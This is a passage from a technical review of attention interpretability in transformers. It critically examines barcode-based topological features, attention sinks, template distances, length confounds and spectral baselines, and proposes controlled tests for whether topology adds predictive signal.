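Attention can also reflect hierarchical structure without forming a tree. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of brackets. The training data was consistent with two rules. The first requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also requires proper nesting, so that no closing bracket comes before its partner. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the models never saw strings like "())(", which satisfies only the first rule because it has two brackets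 of each kind but closes one too early. Their answers on such strings showed which rule they had learned.

Li and colleagues examined each head's attention from the end-of-text marker. A position is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "())(", only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its weights on violations from its weights on all other positions. For example, if the weights on the four brackets are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 separates them. A head counts as hierarchical if it tracks violations, with either higher or lower weights on them, in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

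Models with such a head on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new ones. Single-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule. A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In this sentence, as in all the training sentences, the main clause's auxiliary verb is also the first auxiliary, so moving the main auxiliary (the hierarchical rule) and moving the first auxiliary give the same question. New sentences in which the two rules give different questions showed which rule each model had learned. Just before the model wrote the question, some heads gave more than 0.2 of their attention to the main auxiliary in at least 80% of sentences. Models with these heads were also more likely to follow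 the hierarchical rule in new sentences.

Neither of the tree-based methods would work well for finding the heads in the bracket models. These heads' pattern lies in the end marker's row, which parsing studies delete. An H0 barcode keeps that row but not the positions, so the end marker's link of length 0.4 would look the same whether it led to the first bracket or the third.

Li and colleagues also replaced the attention of all heads with uniform attention. Accuracy on the new strings fell in bracket models with one type of hierarchical head, which always attends more to violations, as expected if the head helped to apply the nesting rule. A more common type attends to violations only when the last position is a violation, and otherwise attends to the remaining positions. In models with this type, uniform attention raised accuracy, so attention that predicted the rule had hindered its use.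 On familiar strings, uniform attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. In the question models, ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary barely changed behaviour on new sentences.

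## Attention to separators and first tokens as a source of the signal

On CoLA, the three heads with the highest gradient scores attend almost entirely to the separator. Perez and Reinauer found this by plotting the heads' attention for ten acceptable and ten unacceptable sentences; nearly every plot had high values in the separator's column. They had to look at the attention weights themselves because a barcode doesn't identify the token at the centre of a star. These heads hardly link one word to another, so it isn't obvious how their graphs could help predict whether a sentence is acceptable.

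### Bars as links to the separator

Suppose every other token in a sentence gives more than half of its attention to the separator. Each of them then has less than half left for any other word, so every link to the separator is stronger than every link between two words. The maximum spanning tree is a star around the separator, with one H0 bar for each of the other tokens. Since the separator attends mostly to itself, the bar of token $i$ has length

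$$b_i = 1 - w_{i,\text{sep}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{H0 mean} = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq \text{sep}} w_{i,\text{sep}}.$$

The H0 mean of such a head is one minus the average attention that the other tokens give to the separator, which one can compute without a filtration. The full barcode also shows how much this attention varies between tokens, but not which token has which weight. Perez and Reinauer describe this variation in their persistence images, where the points lie close together when all tokens join the separator at similar strengths and spread out when the strengths differ.

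If some tokens attend mainly to other words, the maximum spanning tree may not be a star. The H0 mean still can't exceed the value in the formula, because the star is one possible spanning tree and the maximum tree has at least as much total attention. Strong attention to any single token therefore keeps the H0 mean low, whatever else the head does.

### What the gradient maps show

In Perez and Reinauer's gradient maps for these heads, brighter H0 pixels mostly push the output towards the sentence's true label. The exception is the band between about 0.7 and 0.8 in acceptable sentences, where brighter pixels push the output towards "unacceptable". A bar of that length belongs to a token that joins the rest of the graph through a link of only 0.2 to 0.3. They conclude that a sentence containing such a token is more likely to be classified as unacceptable.

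The general push towards the true label is hard to interpret because a sentence always has one fewer finite H0 bar than it has tokens. A change in attention therefore moves bars from one pixel to another without changing their number, and the effect on the output depends on the difference between the gradients at the two pixels. For example, if the gradient is 2 at distance 0.1 and −1 at distance 0.75, moving a unit of brightness from 0.1 to 0.75 lowers the output by about 3. If the gradient is −2 at both distances, the move has no effect.

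The reversal between the two classes may also come partly from the type of network. If a network consists only of weighted sums and ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero), without constant terms, its output satisfies

$$z = \sum_p I_p\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial I_p},$$

where $I_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$. A positive output then requires the gradients at bright pixels to be positive on balance, and a negative output requires the opposite. Real networks usually have constant terms, so this holds only approximately, but some reversal would appear whatever the network had learned.

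The band between 0.7 and 0.8 is more informative, because it shows a difference between distances within the same sentences. However, the published maps cover only three heads and ten acceptable sentences, and Perez and Reinauer don't identify the tokens whose bars fall in the band. If these weakly attached tokens mark errors, they should often lie where a sentence goes wrong. BLiMP would suit a test of this, since each of its pairs shows where the acceptable and unacceptable sentences differ.

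### Is attention to the separator a way of doing nothing?

*What Does BERT Look At?* suggests that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when the head's function doesn't apply to a word, that word's attention has to go somewhere. For example, in layer 8, head 10, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns attend mostly to the separator.

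Clark and colleagues found that the separator gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the passage's other separator. This counts against another explanation, that the separator collects information about the whole passage for other heads to read, because it would then need to attend broadly to the text. They also measured the gradient of BERT's loss on its original task, predicting hidden words, with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention are very small. Clark and colleagues interpret this to mean that attending more or less to the separator doesn't substantially change BERT's output.

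The gradient result supports a narrower claim because it concerns a change in one weight while the others stay fixed, whereas a head's attention weights must sum to one. Moving attention $\delta$ from the separator to word $j$ changes the head's output by $\delta(v_j - v_{\text{sep}})$, where $v_j$ and $v_{\text{sep}}$ are value vectors. If $v_{\text{sep}}$ is close to zero, the gradient for the separator's weight is small, but the move still adds about $\delta v_j$ to the output. So the separator may contribute almost nothing itself, while the amount of attention it receives determines how much the other words contribute.

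Perez and Reinauer argue that their result changes the no-op view. Since their classifier can judge sentences from attention to the separator, they conclude that this attention does more than let a head stay idle. But a default can be informative to an outside classifier even if it does nothing inside the model. If the separator's value vector is negligible, a separator head's output $o_i$ for token $i$ satisfies

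$$\lVert o_i \rVert \le (1 - w_{i,\text{sep}})\,\max_{j \neq \text{sep}} \lVert v_j \rVert = b_i\,\max_{j \neq \text{sep}} \lVert v_j \rVert .$$

The length of a token's bar then limits how much the head can affect that token. Under the no-op hypothesis, the barcode records how active the head could be across the sentence, and it would not be surprising if this differed between acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

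The weight left on the separator can also show how often a head's function applies, though the barcode may miss this. Take a head that links direct objects to their verbs and reads "The girl fed the small dog". With BERT's two markers, the sentence has eight tokens. Suppose every token except "dog" and the separator gives 0.9 to the separator, and consider three possibilities for "dog":

| Attention from "dog" | Average weight on the separator | H0 bars |
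|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to the separator | 0.90 | seven of length 0.1 |
| 0.9 to "fed", 0.1 to the separator | 0.79 | seven of length 0.1 |
| 0.5 to "fed", 0.4 to the separator | 0.83 | six of length 0.1, one of length 0.5 |

In the second row, the head identifies the object and the separator receives less attention, but the barcode is the same as when the head does nothing. The barcode changes only in the third row, where "dog" divides its attention. H0 bars are thus better at detecting tokens without any strong link than at counting how often a head's function applies. The band between 0.7 and 0.8 fits this because its tokens have only weak links to the rest of the graph.

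There is a similar case in vision models. *ASAP* (2026), a method for discarding less relevant parts of an image, judges other tokens' relevance by their distance from the token that attracts the most attention, though it treats that token as uninformative in itself.

Perez and Reinauer's experiment therefore doesn't refute the no-op hypothesis, because they didn't change BERT's attention to see whether its output changed. We also can't assume that the hypothesis holds for their heads, because Clark and colleagues tested BERT as first released, while Perez and Reinauer fine-tuned it on CoLA. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that both markers receive a lot of attention after fine-tuning, depending on the task, and that their functions are not well understood. Repeating the gradient measurement on the CoLA model, with its classification loss, would be a more direct test.

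### First tokens as attention sinks

In decoder models, the first token usually takes the separator's place. It is often a special marker for the beginning of the text, and researchers call a token that attracts attention in this way an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measure how common sinks are with the sink rate, the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

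$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w^{(\ell,h)}_{i1} > \varepsilon\right].$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer and $T$ the number of tokens. With a threshold of 0.8, the rate is 46% for LLaMA 3.1 8B, 73% for the 70B model and 78% for the 405B model. By the same argument as for separator heads, a head above this threshold has an H0 mean of at most about 0.2 for a long text. So attention to one token keeps the H0 mean in the bottom fifth of its range in nearly half of the 8B model's 1,024 heads.

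Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Attention repeatedly averages information from different tokens, which can make their vectors too similar over many layers or long texts. The paper derives a limit on how much one token can influence another by multiplying the attention weights along each route through the layers and adding up the routes. Attention to the sink leaves less weight for routes through other tokens. If each token puts 0.9 of its attention on the sink in two successive layers, two-step routes through other tokens have a combined weight of at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 (ignoring the connections that carry each token's own vector forward).

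If this account is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. The LLaMA figures fit the first prediction, and a training experiment supports the second. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of text, varying only the context length. Sinks were nearly absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer context lengths, although the models reached similar losses.

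Their test on Gemma 7B is harder to interpret. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the start marker. But removing a marker the model depends on may disrupt it in other ways. In a small model they trained with the marker always in first position, removing it cut the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

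Sinks in decoders can also act as a default, like BERT's separator. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma's first layer that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start marker. The marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head adds little by default. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also finds that the first token has unusually small value vectors. The link between bar length and a head's activity may therefore hold for many decoder heads too.

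### Betti numbers of graphs with sinks

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, argue that attention sinks act as geometric reference points that help a model represent how token vectors relate to one another. They support this partly with persistent homology. Some models have one such point, usually the first token, while others have several. Encoders use the start of the text as the reference point in early layers and the end in later ones.

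The topological analysis used 500 Wikipedia sentences about science, mathematics and medicine, with 6 to 50 tokens each. Ruscio and colleagues took one minus attention as the distance and reported averages by layer for a range of decoders and two encoders:

| Model | Components, early → late | Loops, early → late | H0 persistence, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.43 → 26.43 | 0 → 0 | 0.057 → 0.162 |
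| Mistral-7B | 27.24 → 27.24 | 0 → 0 | 0.031 → 0.111 |
| Gemma-7B | 26.11 → 26.11 | 0 → 0 | 0.202 → 0.518 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.16 → 17.97 | 0 → 0 | 0.238 → 0.154 |
| BERT-base | 4.48 → 4.33 | 15.40 → 2.79 | 0.045 → 0.019 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 22.68 → 1.69 | 19.69 → 3.11 | 0.052 → 0.016 |

Ruscio and colleagues interpret the constant component counts in Llama, Mistral and Gemma as evidence of a stable structure around one reference point. A simpler explanation is that the counts are sentence lengths. Counting all the H0 bars in any layer gives the number of tokens, and an average of 26 or 27 is plausible for these sentences. But BERT's count of 4.48 can't be a sentence length, since the shortest sentence has six tokens. The diagonal of the matrix may explain BERT's low count. If the software uses one minus a token's attention to itself as the token's birth value, a token with a stronger link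 to another token may produce no bar.

The absence of loops in decoders is also ambiguous. A perfect star has no loops, but the causal mask could also explain their absence. The method description doesn't mention symmetrising the distance matrix, and in a decoder every entry above the diagonal is 1. Software that reads only those entries would find no loops in any decoder head, with or without a sink.

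In the usual construction, a stronger sink makes H0 bars shorter, since a token that gives the sink 0.9 of its attention has a bar of at most 0.1. This is a further problem for Ruscio and colleagues' interpretation, which takes the rise in Gemma's persistence from 0.202 to 0.518 to mean that its reference point becomes more dominant. Other measures in the study give better support for star-shaped graphs. For example, when the researchers kept only Llama-3.2-3B's attention weights above 0.1, the graphs scored between 0.93 and 0.97 for similarity to an ideal star.

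Sinks can also affect topological hallucination detectors. *HalluZig* averages attention over all the heads in a layer and keeps only the strongest links. In a model with strong sinks, these would include many links to the first token. TOHA, the detector of Bazarova and colleagues, treats the whole prompt as one piece. If that piece includes the first token, a response token that gives 0.9 of its attention to the sink gets a bar of 0.1, the same as if it had given that attention to a relevant passage.

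### Removing the sink

To find out how much of the signal comes from sinks, one would remove them from the attention graphs and rank the heads again:

1. Run the model on the full text and save each head's attention matrix.
2. Delete the rows and columns of the sink tokens.
3. Divide each remaining row by its sum, so that its weights again add up to one.
4. Recompute the barcodes, retrain the classifier and rank the heads on the same training data, then test on the same held-out sentences.

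If $S$ is the set of sinks, the new weights are

$$w'_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{k \in S} w_{ik}}, \qquad i, j \notin S.$$

Suppose "dog" gives 0.8 of its attention to the separator, 0.15 to "fed" and 0.05 to "small". After the separator is removed, "fed" gets 0.75 and "small" gets 0.25. Without the third step, the weight on "fed" would stay at 0.15, and the barcode would still reflect how much attention went to the separator.

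Rescaling can also magnify noise. A token that gives 0.98 of its attention to the separator, 0.015 to "fed" and 0.005 to "small" ends up with the same weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the two words. A head that was almost inactive would then appear to link words strongly. One could report results separately for tokens that gave, say, at least a tenth of their attention to other words before rescaling.

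It is important to edit the attention matrix rather than the text, because removing the start marker from the input changes the attention weights themselves, as experiments by Barbero and colleagues show. Another token may also become the sink. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) tested this in two language models that take graphs as input. After the researchers pruned the original sink tokens, the role spread over many other positions in LLaGA, while TEA-GLM mostly formed no new sinks.

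For BERT, the deleted tokens should include the classification token and the separator, and perhaps punctuation. In Qwen2.5-7B, Ruscio and colleagues found heads that specialise in commas, so deleting only the first token would leave some attention sinks in place. Measuring which tokens attract attention in a separate set of texts would let researchers choose which to delete before seeing the results.

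Two comparisons would make the outcome easier to interpret. The first is to delete the same number of randomly chosen ordinary tokens, which shows how much accuracy falls because the graph is smaller. The second is to keep only the sorted list of each head's attention weights to the sink. If this list predicts acceptability as well as the full barcode does, and the top heads lose their rank when the sink is removed, their signal comes from attachment to the sink. Heads that keep their rank must carry information in the links between other tokens.

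Parsing studies routinely delete special tokens, but no published study appears to have deleted them before computing barcodes and then ranked the heads again for a prediction task. The closest attempt, an unreviewed blog post titled *Attention Sinks Play Topologically Important Roles in Current LLM Architecture* (2025), compares H1 bars in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the first token masked and unmasked. Masking reduced the loops' total lifetime in some earlier heads and increased it in many deeper ones. The post includes no prediction task, and its author says the analysis seems to hold only for the model and prompt used.

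The post claims that the sink suppresses loops in deeper layers, but geometry alone could explain the effect. A star-shaped graph has no H1 bars when triangles are filled, so deleting its hub can expose loops among the remaining links.

In one head in layer 19, masking the sink also revealed induction links in a repeated sentence, such as one from the second "quick" to the first "brown". The author infers that the sink cuts these links to stop the model from copying. But the plots show only the strongest links, so the induction links may have been present before masking, but weaker than the links to the sink.

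## Topological features against simple attention-pattern templates

When a head's spanning tree is a star around the separator, its H0 mean only reflects how much attention the separator receives, which one can measure directly. Before concluding that a head carries topological signal, one should therefore check that its barcode predicts the label better than direct measurements do. The template distances, one set of direct measurements, come from the same 2021 paper as the barcode features.

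### Measuring the distance to a template

Let $A$ be a head's attention matrix and $T$ a template, with a 1 in every cell where an idealised head would attend and 0 elsewhere. Kushnareva and colleagues use five templates: previous token, next token, classification token, separator and punctuation. The distance is

$$d(A,T) = \frac{\lVert A-T\rVert_F}{\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert_F^2+\lVert T\rVert_F^2}},$$

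where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Squaring and expanding gives

$$d^2 = 1-\frac{2\,\langle A,T\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert_F^2+|T|}.$$

Here $\langle A,T\rangle$ is the total attention on the template's cells and $|T|$ is the number of ones in the template. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if no attention falls on those cells. It also depends on $\lVert A\rVert_F^2$, which is large when a head concentrates its attention on few tokens, so the distance partly measures concentration.

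Suppose three heads process a text of four tokens. Each token with a target gives 0.8 of its attention to that target and 0.2 to itself, and a token without a target attends only to itself. For all three heads, $\lVert A\rVert_F^2 = 3(0.64+0.04)+1 = 3.04$. The previous-token head puts 2.4 units of attention on the three cells of the previous-token template, so $d^2 = 1 - 4.8/6.04 \approx 0.205$ and $d \approx 0.45$.

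| Head | H0 mean | Distance to previous-token template | Distance to next-token template | Distance to first-token template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Next token | 0.2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| First token | 0.2 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.18 |

The templates distinguish heads that have the same barcode, because barcodes ignore order and direction. But a head that avoids the cells of every template is at distance 1 from all of them, whether it puts 0.9 of its attention on a single word or spreads it thinly. The H0 mean would separate those two cases. If barcodes add anything to templates, it is probably for heads whose patterns no template covers.

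Templates have a confound of their own. Suppose a text has $k$ punctuation marks and every token divides its attention evenly among them. The punctuation template has a 1 in all $k$ columns, but each row of attention can only sum to one, so

$$d^2 = \frac{(k-1)^2}{k^2+1}.$$

The distance for this ideal punctuation head is 0 when there is one punctuation mark, 0.45 when there are two and 0.78 when there are five. A classifier could therefore use the distance to count commas and full stops, which may help it detect machine-written text but has little to do with how the head behaves.

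### Three sets of machine-written text

Kushnareva and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each feature family and on all three together. The table also gives their results for a linear layer on the output of a frozen BERT and for a fully fine-tuned BERT.

| Features | Web texts | Amazon reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template distances | 85.4% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Threshold counts | 86.9% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
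| Barcode statistics | 84.2% | 60.3% | 61.5% |
| All three families | 87.7% | 61.1% | 63.6% |
| Linear layer on frozen BERT | 77.4% | 54.4% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 88.7% | 60.1% | 62.9% |

The test sets contain 5,000, 8,000 and 8,000 texts, half of them written by humans, so each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. If two classifiers made independent errors, the 95% margin for the gap between them would be about 1.4 points on the web texts and 1.5 on the other two sets. The true margins are probably smaller, since classifiers tested on the same texts tend to misclassify the same ones.

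Threshold counts score 1.5 points higher than templates on the web texts, 1.4 lower on the reviews and 0.7 higher on the news. Only the web-text gap exceeds its margin, and only slightly. Barcode statistics score lower than templates on all three sets, by 1.2, 0.7 and 0.8 points respectively. None of these three gaps is convincing alone, but their average of 0.9 is about twice its standard error, even if the errors are independent.

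Comparing the first and fourth rows shows what topology adds to templates. The other two feature families raise accuracy by 2.3 points on web texts, 0.1 on reviews and 1.3 on news, and only the gain on web texts is clearly larger than sampling error. Part of that gain may come from having more features, because each head has five template distances in total but five threshold counts at each threshold. The paper reports that its features beat simpler baselines by up to 10 points. Templates alone provide 8.0 of the 10.3 points gained over the frozen BERT on web texts, 6.6 of 6.7 on reviews and 8.5 of 9.8 on news.

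The best argument for barcodes here is that one barcode statistic works almost as well as all of them. The H0 sum alone reaches 82% on the web texts, and all the other statistics, including those for loops, add only about two points. The H0 sum contains no information about word order, yet it comes within 3.4 points of the five template distances combined. The paper gives no score for a single template, which would be the natural comparison.

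Threshold counts also seem somewhat robust. Kushnareva and colleagues trained a classifier on these counts using text from the smallest GPT-2, and its accuracy dropped only slightly on text from three larger GPT-2 models. But these counts include plain edge counts, so the result doesn't show that robustness requires topology.

### Template distances inside the "TDA" set

In their work on acceptability, Cherniavskii and colleagues compare a classifier that uses only H0 means with one that uses a larger feature set they label "TDA" (topological data analysis). The larger set includes distances to the templates and adds a template for attention to the current token, so its advantage over H0 means is not purely topological.

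For a BERT fine-tuned on CoLA, the larger set raises the Matthews correlation from 0.635 to 0.725 on sentences from familiar publications, and from 0.542 to 0.565 on sentences from unfamiliar ones. The second gain is much smaller than the margin of error AlMarri found for such sentences.

Results in other languages are less consistent. With a frozen Italian BERT, H0 means reach a correlation of only 0.055 on the test set, and the larger set reaches 0.352. Most of the larger set's signal must come from features other than average bar length, which could be templates, edge counts, loops or sentence length. With a fine-tuned Swedish BERT, the larger set does worse than H0 means on the development set (0.442 against 0.542) and better on the test set (0.478 against 0.375). The paper doesn't report scores for templates alone or for the larger set without them.

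The analysis of principal components gives a rough idea of how much templates contribute to the English classifier. Ten components have an average absolute Shapley value above 0.2:

| Main content | Components | Combined importance | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph and barcode features | 1, 7, 24, 2 | 4.28 | 72% |
| Template distances only | 9, 12, 20, 15 | 1.15 | 19% |
| Sentence length | 0 | 0.27 | 5% |
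| Topological features and templates mixed | 16 | 0.24 | 4% |

The classifier uses the templates but relies much more on the graph features. However, component 1 accounts for over half of the total, and it mostly reflects how many attention weights exceed a threshold. The large share for graph features is therefore not evidence that the shape of the graph matters.

Template distances are also faster to compute. Cherniavskii and colleagues report that barcodes took about 70% of the computing time for these features, threshold features 24% and template distances 6%.

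### Edge counts and largest weights

A classifier can do well without templates. In *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, Kushnareva and colleagues used only $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ at six thresholds, from all 144 heads of a fine-tuned BERT. The resulting Matthews correlations were close to those of BERT itself:

| Classifier | CoLA, public evaluation set | CoLA, hidden test set | Short film reviews | Spam |
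|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.559 | 0.492 | 0.833 | 0.941 |
| Betti numbers, 144 heads | 0.549 | 0.508 | 0.812 | 0.950 |
| Betti numbers, 12 best heads | 0.532 | 0.463 | 0.805 | 0.878 |
| Betti numbers, best head | 0.427 | 0.385 | 0.735 | 0.606 |

These features contain no information about token order, so order-based templates can't be responsible for the result. Edge counts could be, because for a plain graph

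$$\beta_1-\beta_0 = |E|-|V|.$$

A linear classifier given both Betti numbers can compute $|E|-|V|$ at each threshold. Taking the difference between two thresholds cancels the number of tokens and leaves the number of edges whose weights lie between them, regardless of where those edges are in the graph. A control with edge counts and sentence length alone would show how much the number of components adds, but the paper doesn't include one.

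At thresholds above 0.5, the control would be almost the same as the Betti numbers. A token can give more than half of its attention to at most one token. In a decoder these strong links point backwards, so they can't form a loop, and each one reduces the number of components by one. Therefore $\beta_0 = n-|E|$, and the number of edges determines the number of components. In an encoder the two counts can differ from this relation, but only if strong links form a directed cycle of three or more tokens.

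A similar argument limits what the H0 mean can add in a decoder. Linking every token after the first to the earlier token it attends to most gives a spanning tree. The maximum spanning tree has at least as much total attention, so

$$\text{H0 mean} \;\le\; 1-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\max_{j<i} w_{ij}.$$

The two sides are equal if each of these tokens gives more than half of its attention to one earlier token, because then there are only $n-1$ links above 0.5 and the tree uses all of them. For such heads, the H0 mean is one minus the average largest weight, so it can be computed without a filtration.

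The quantities differ when tokens divide their attention. Suppose token 2 gives 0.1 of its attention to token 1 and the rest to itself, while token 3 gives 0.45 to each of the first two tokens. The maximum spanning tree uses both of token 3's links, so the H0 mean is 0.55, while the right-hand side is 1 − (0.1 + 0.45)/2 = 0.725. The H0 mean is lower because token 3 connects two tokens that are only weakly linked to each other, which a list of largest weights doesn't show.

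The bound in this form doesn't apply to BERT, but barcodes also showed no advantage over such simple statistics for BERT in AlMarri's re-test on CoLA.

### Text length

The number of H0 bars is the number of tokens minus one, so any feature set that includes it also includes text length. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* uses the total number of bars as one of five features in each dimension. Its best classifier identifies vulnerable code with 65% accuracy, compared with 72% for a fine-tuned code model. The code samples have up to 150 tokens, and longer functions may be more likely to contain a flaw. The paper reports no baseline for length, edge counts or templates, so we can't tell how much of the 65% requires topology.

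Cutting every text off at the same length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Kushnareva and colleagues use a limit of 128 tokens, so only texts shorter than that still differ in length. Human news articles have an average length of 721 (standard deviation 636), and machine-written ones 519 (standard deviation 203). If these are token counts, plausible distributions would put 11% to 18% of the human articles below the limit, but at most 3% of the machine-written ones. Labelling every article below the limit "human" and all the others "machine-written" would then give 55% to 57% accuracy. All the features together reach 63.6%, so length could account for roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

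The same estimate for the web texts gives 53% to 56%, far below the 87.7% for all features. In the Amazon reviews, the lengths of human-written and machine-written texts have almost the same average and spread, so length probably contributes very little there.

Length is a larger problem in hallucination detection, where the classifier sees complete answers. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, found that controlling for length reduced the AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) of their attention features by up to 0.28. A loss that large would lower a good detector's score from 0.85 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. Dividing an H0 sum by the number of response tokens, as Bazarova and colleagues do, removes its direct growth with length but not indirect effects, such as later tokens having more earlier tokens to attend to.

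### Spectral features and entropy

Spectral features, which are eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix derived from attention, are another rival to barcodes. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, detect wrong answers from the eigenvalues of a graph Laplacian. For a decoder head they define it as $L = D - A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the average attention each token receives from itself and all later tokens. Since $L$ is zero above the diagonal, its eigenvalues are simply its diagonal entries:

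$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{n-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{n} w_{ui} - w_{ii}.$$

The spectral features only measure how much attention each token receives on average beyond what it gives itself, regardless of which later tokens provide it. For example, in a text of three tokens, suppose token 2 gives itself a weight of 0.1 and token 3 gives token 2 a weight of 0.7. Token 2 receives an average of 0.4, so its eigenvalue is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

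Binkowski and colleagues sort the eigenvalues of each head, keep the largest ones, reduce the features from all heads to 512 principal components and train a logistic regression. They compare this with two simpler options. The eigenvalues of the attention matrix itself are the tokens' weights on themselves, and the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of those weights, which gives one number per head. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B:

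| Features | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | 0.769 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Largest self-attention weights | 0.782 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |

A single number per head, which depends only on self-attention, scores within 0.015 to 0.061 of the Laplacian eigenvalues on every dataset. Any topological detector for such models should therefore have to beat self-attention. The comparison doesn't include barcode features or templates, and the scores don't control for length.

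Bazarova and colleagues compare a topological detector with other methods, but the methods use different amounts of label information. On CoQA with Mistral-7B, their detector scores 0.89 and LLM-Check, which introduced the log-determinant score, gets 0.60. The topological detector uses 100 labelled examples to choose heads, whereas LLM-Check uses no labels. In experiments by Binkowski and colleagues, summing the log-determinants of all heads without labels gives only 0.493 on CoQA, while training a classifier on the same log-determinants, one per head, gives 0.769. Access to labels and to individual heads can therefore raise the score by 0.28 without changing the feature, nearly as much as the 0.29 gap between the two detectors.

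The same study by Bazarova and colleagues also tests a baseline that uses the entropy of Mistral-7B's output predictions and no attention graphs. It matches the topological detector on news summaries, where both score 0.60, and beats it on XSum, 0.71 to 0.66.

Row and column totals can't replace every measure of structure. Dahlem and colleagues point out that two attention matrices can have the same totals but different structure. Every row and column sums to one both when each token attends only to itself and when attention is uniform, but the second singular value is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. To check that their own measure reflects learned structure, they compared each attention matrix with randomised ones that obey the same constraints. Hallucinated samples still differed systematically from what randomisation would produce.

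Their measure, conductance, is low when attention has a bottleneck. Hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance on the HaluEval benchmark and high conductance on MedHallu. If H0 bars behave similarly, a test should either fit the direction of the effect for each dataset, or set it in advance and count a reversal as a failure.

### A fair test

No published study appears to have compared barcodes, templates, concentration and length for the same heads. One could do so with a series of nested models, each of which adds features to the one before. For one head and one text, the full model is

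$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = f(n) + \alpha\cdot c + \beta\cdot t + \gamma\cdot b.$$

Here $f(n)$ is a flexible function of the number of tokens, and $c$ contains measures of concentration, such as entropy, the average largest weight, the average self-attention and the number of edges above a few thresholds. The vector $t$ contains the average attention on each template's cells rather than the template distance, which also reflects concentration, and $b$ contains the barcode features. If including $b$ does not improve the model's predictions on new texts, the head's barcode adds nothing to the simpler measurements.

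The test should also compare texts of equal length, because $f(n)$ might not capture every effect of length. BLiMP would be suitable, since the two sentences in most of its pairs have the same number of tokens.

Adding $b$ also gives the classifier more features, which could help or hurt by itself. To keep the number of features equal, one can replace $b$ with the same barcode features computed from a rewired graph, which keeps the attention weights but moves them to different edges. There are at least two ways to rewire the graph.

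The simpler way is to shuffle all the edge lengths of the symmetrised graph. This preserves the number of edges at every threshold, so any change in $\beta_0$ comes from how the edges are arranged. Take a graph of four tokens with three edges of length 0.2 and three of length 0.9. There are 20 ways to place the short edges. In 16 of them, the short edges form a spanning tree and the H0 mean is 0.2. In the other four, they form a triangle that leaves one token out, and the mean is 1.3/3, or about 0.43. The average over all 20 is about 0.25. A head whose short edges always formed a spanning tree would therefore have an H0 mean only about 0.05 below the shuffled average.

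A stricter control shuffles the weights within each row but leaves each token's weight on itself in place. In a decoder, a token's other weights would move only among earlier tokens. The shuffle keeps each row's entropy and largest weight but changes which tokens receive the attention. It also breaks up attention sinks, so a head might pass only because many tokens attend to the same one. The template weights in $t$ account for the common sinks, and adding the largest column total to $c$ would account for the rest.

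One would repeat this for every head and rank the heads by how much the real barcode improves on the rewired one. With 144 heads and a 5% threshold, about seven would pass by chance, so the highest-ranked heads need confirmation on separate texts. The ranking could differ considerably from one based on the barcode alone. In a decoder, if every token in a head gives more than half of its attention to one earlier token, shuffling the head's rows leaves its H0 bars unchanged. The real H0 bars then can't improve on the rewired ones, however well the head's H0 mean predicts the label.

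## Predictive importance and causal importance

Even if a head's barcode predicts a label better than any simpler measurement, the model might give the same answers without that head. A classifier can predict the label from the barcode because the head's attention weights vary with the label, but the head's effect on the model depends on how later layers use its output.

### Two definitions

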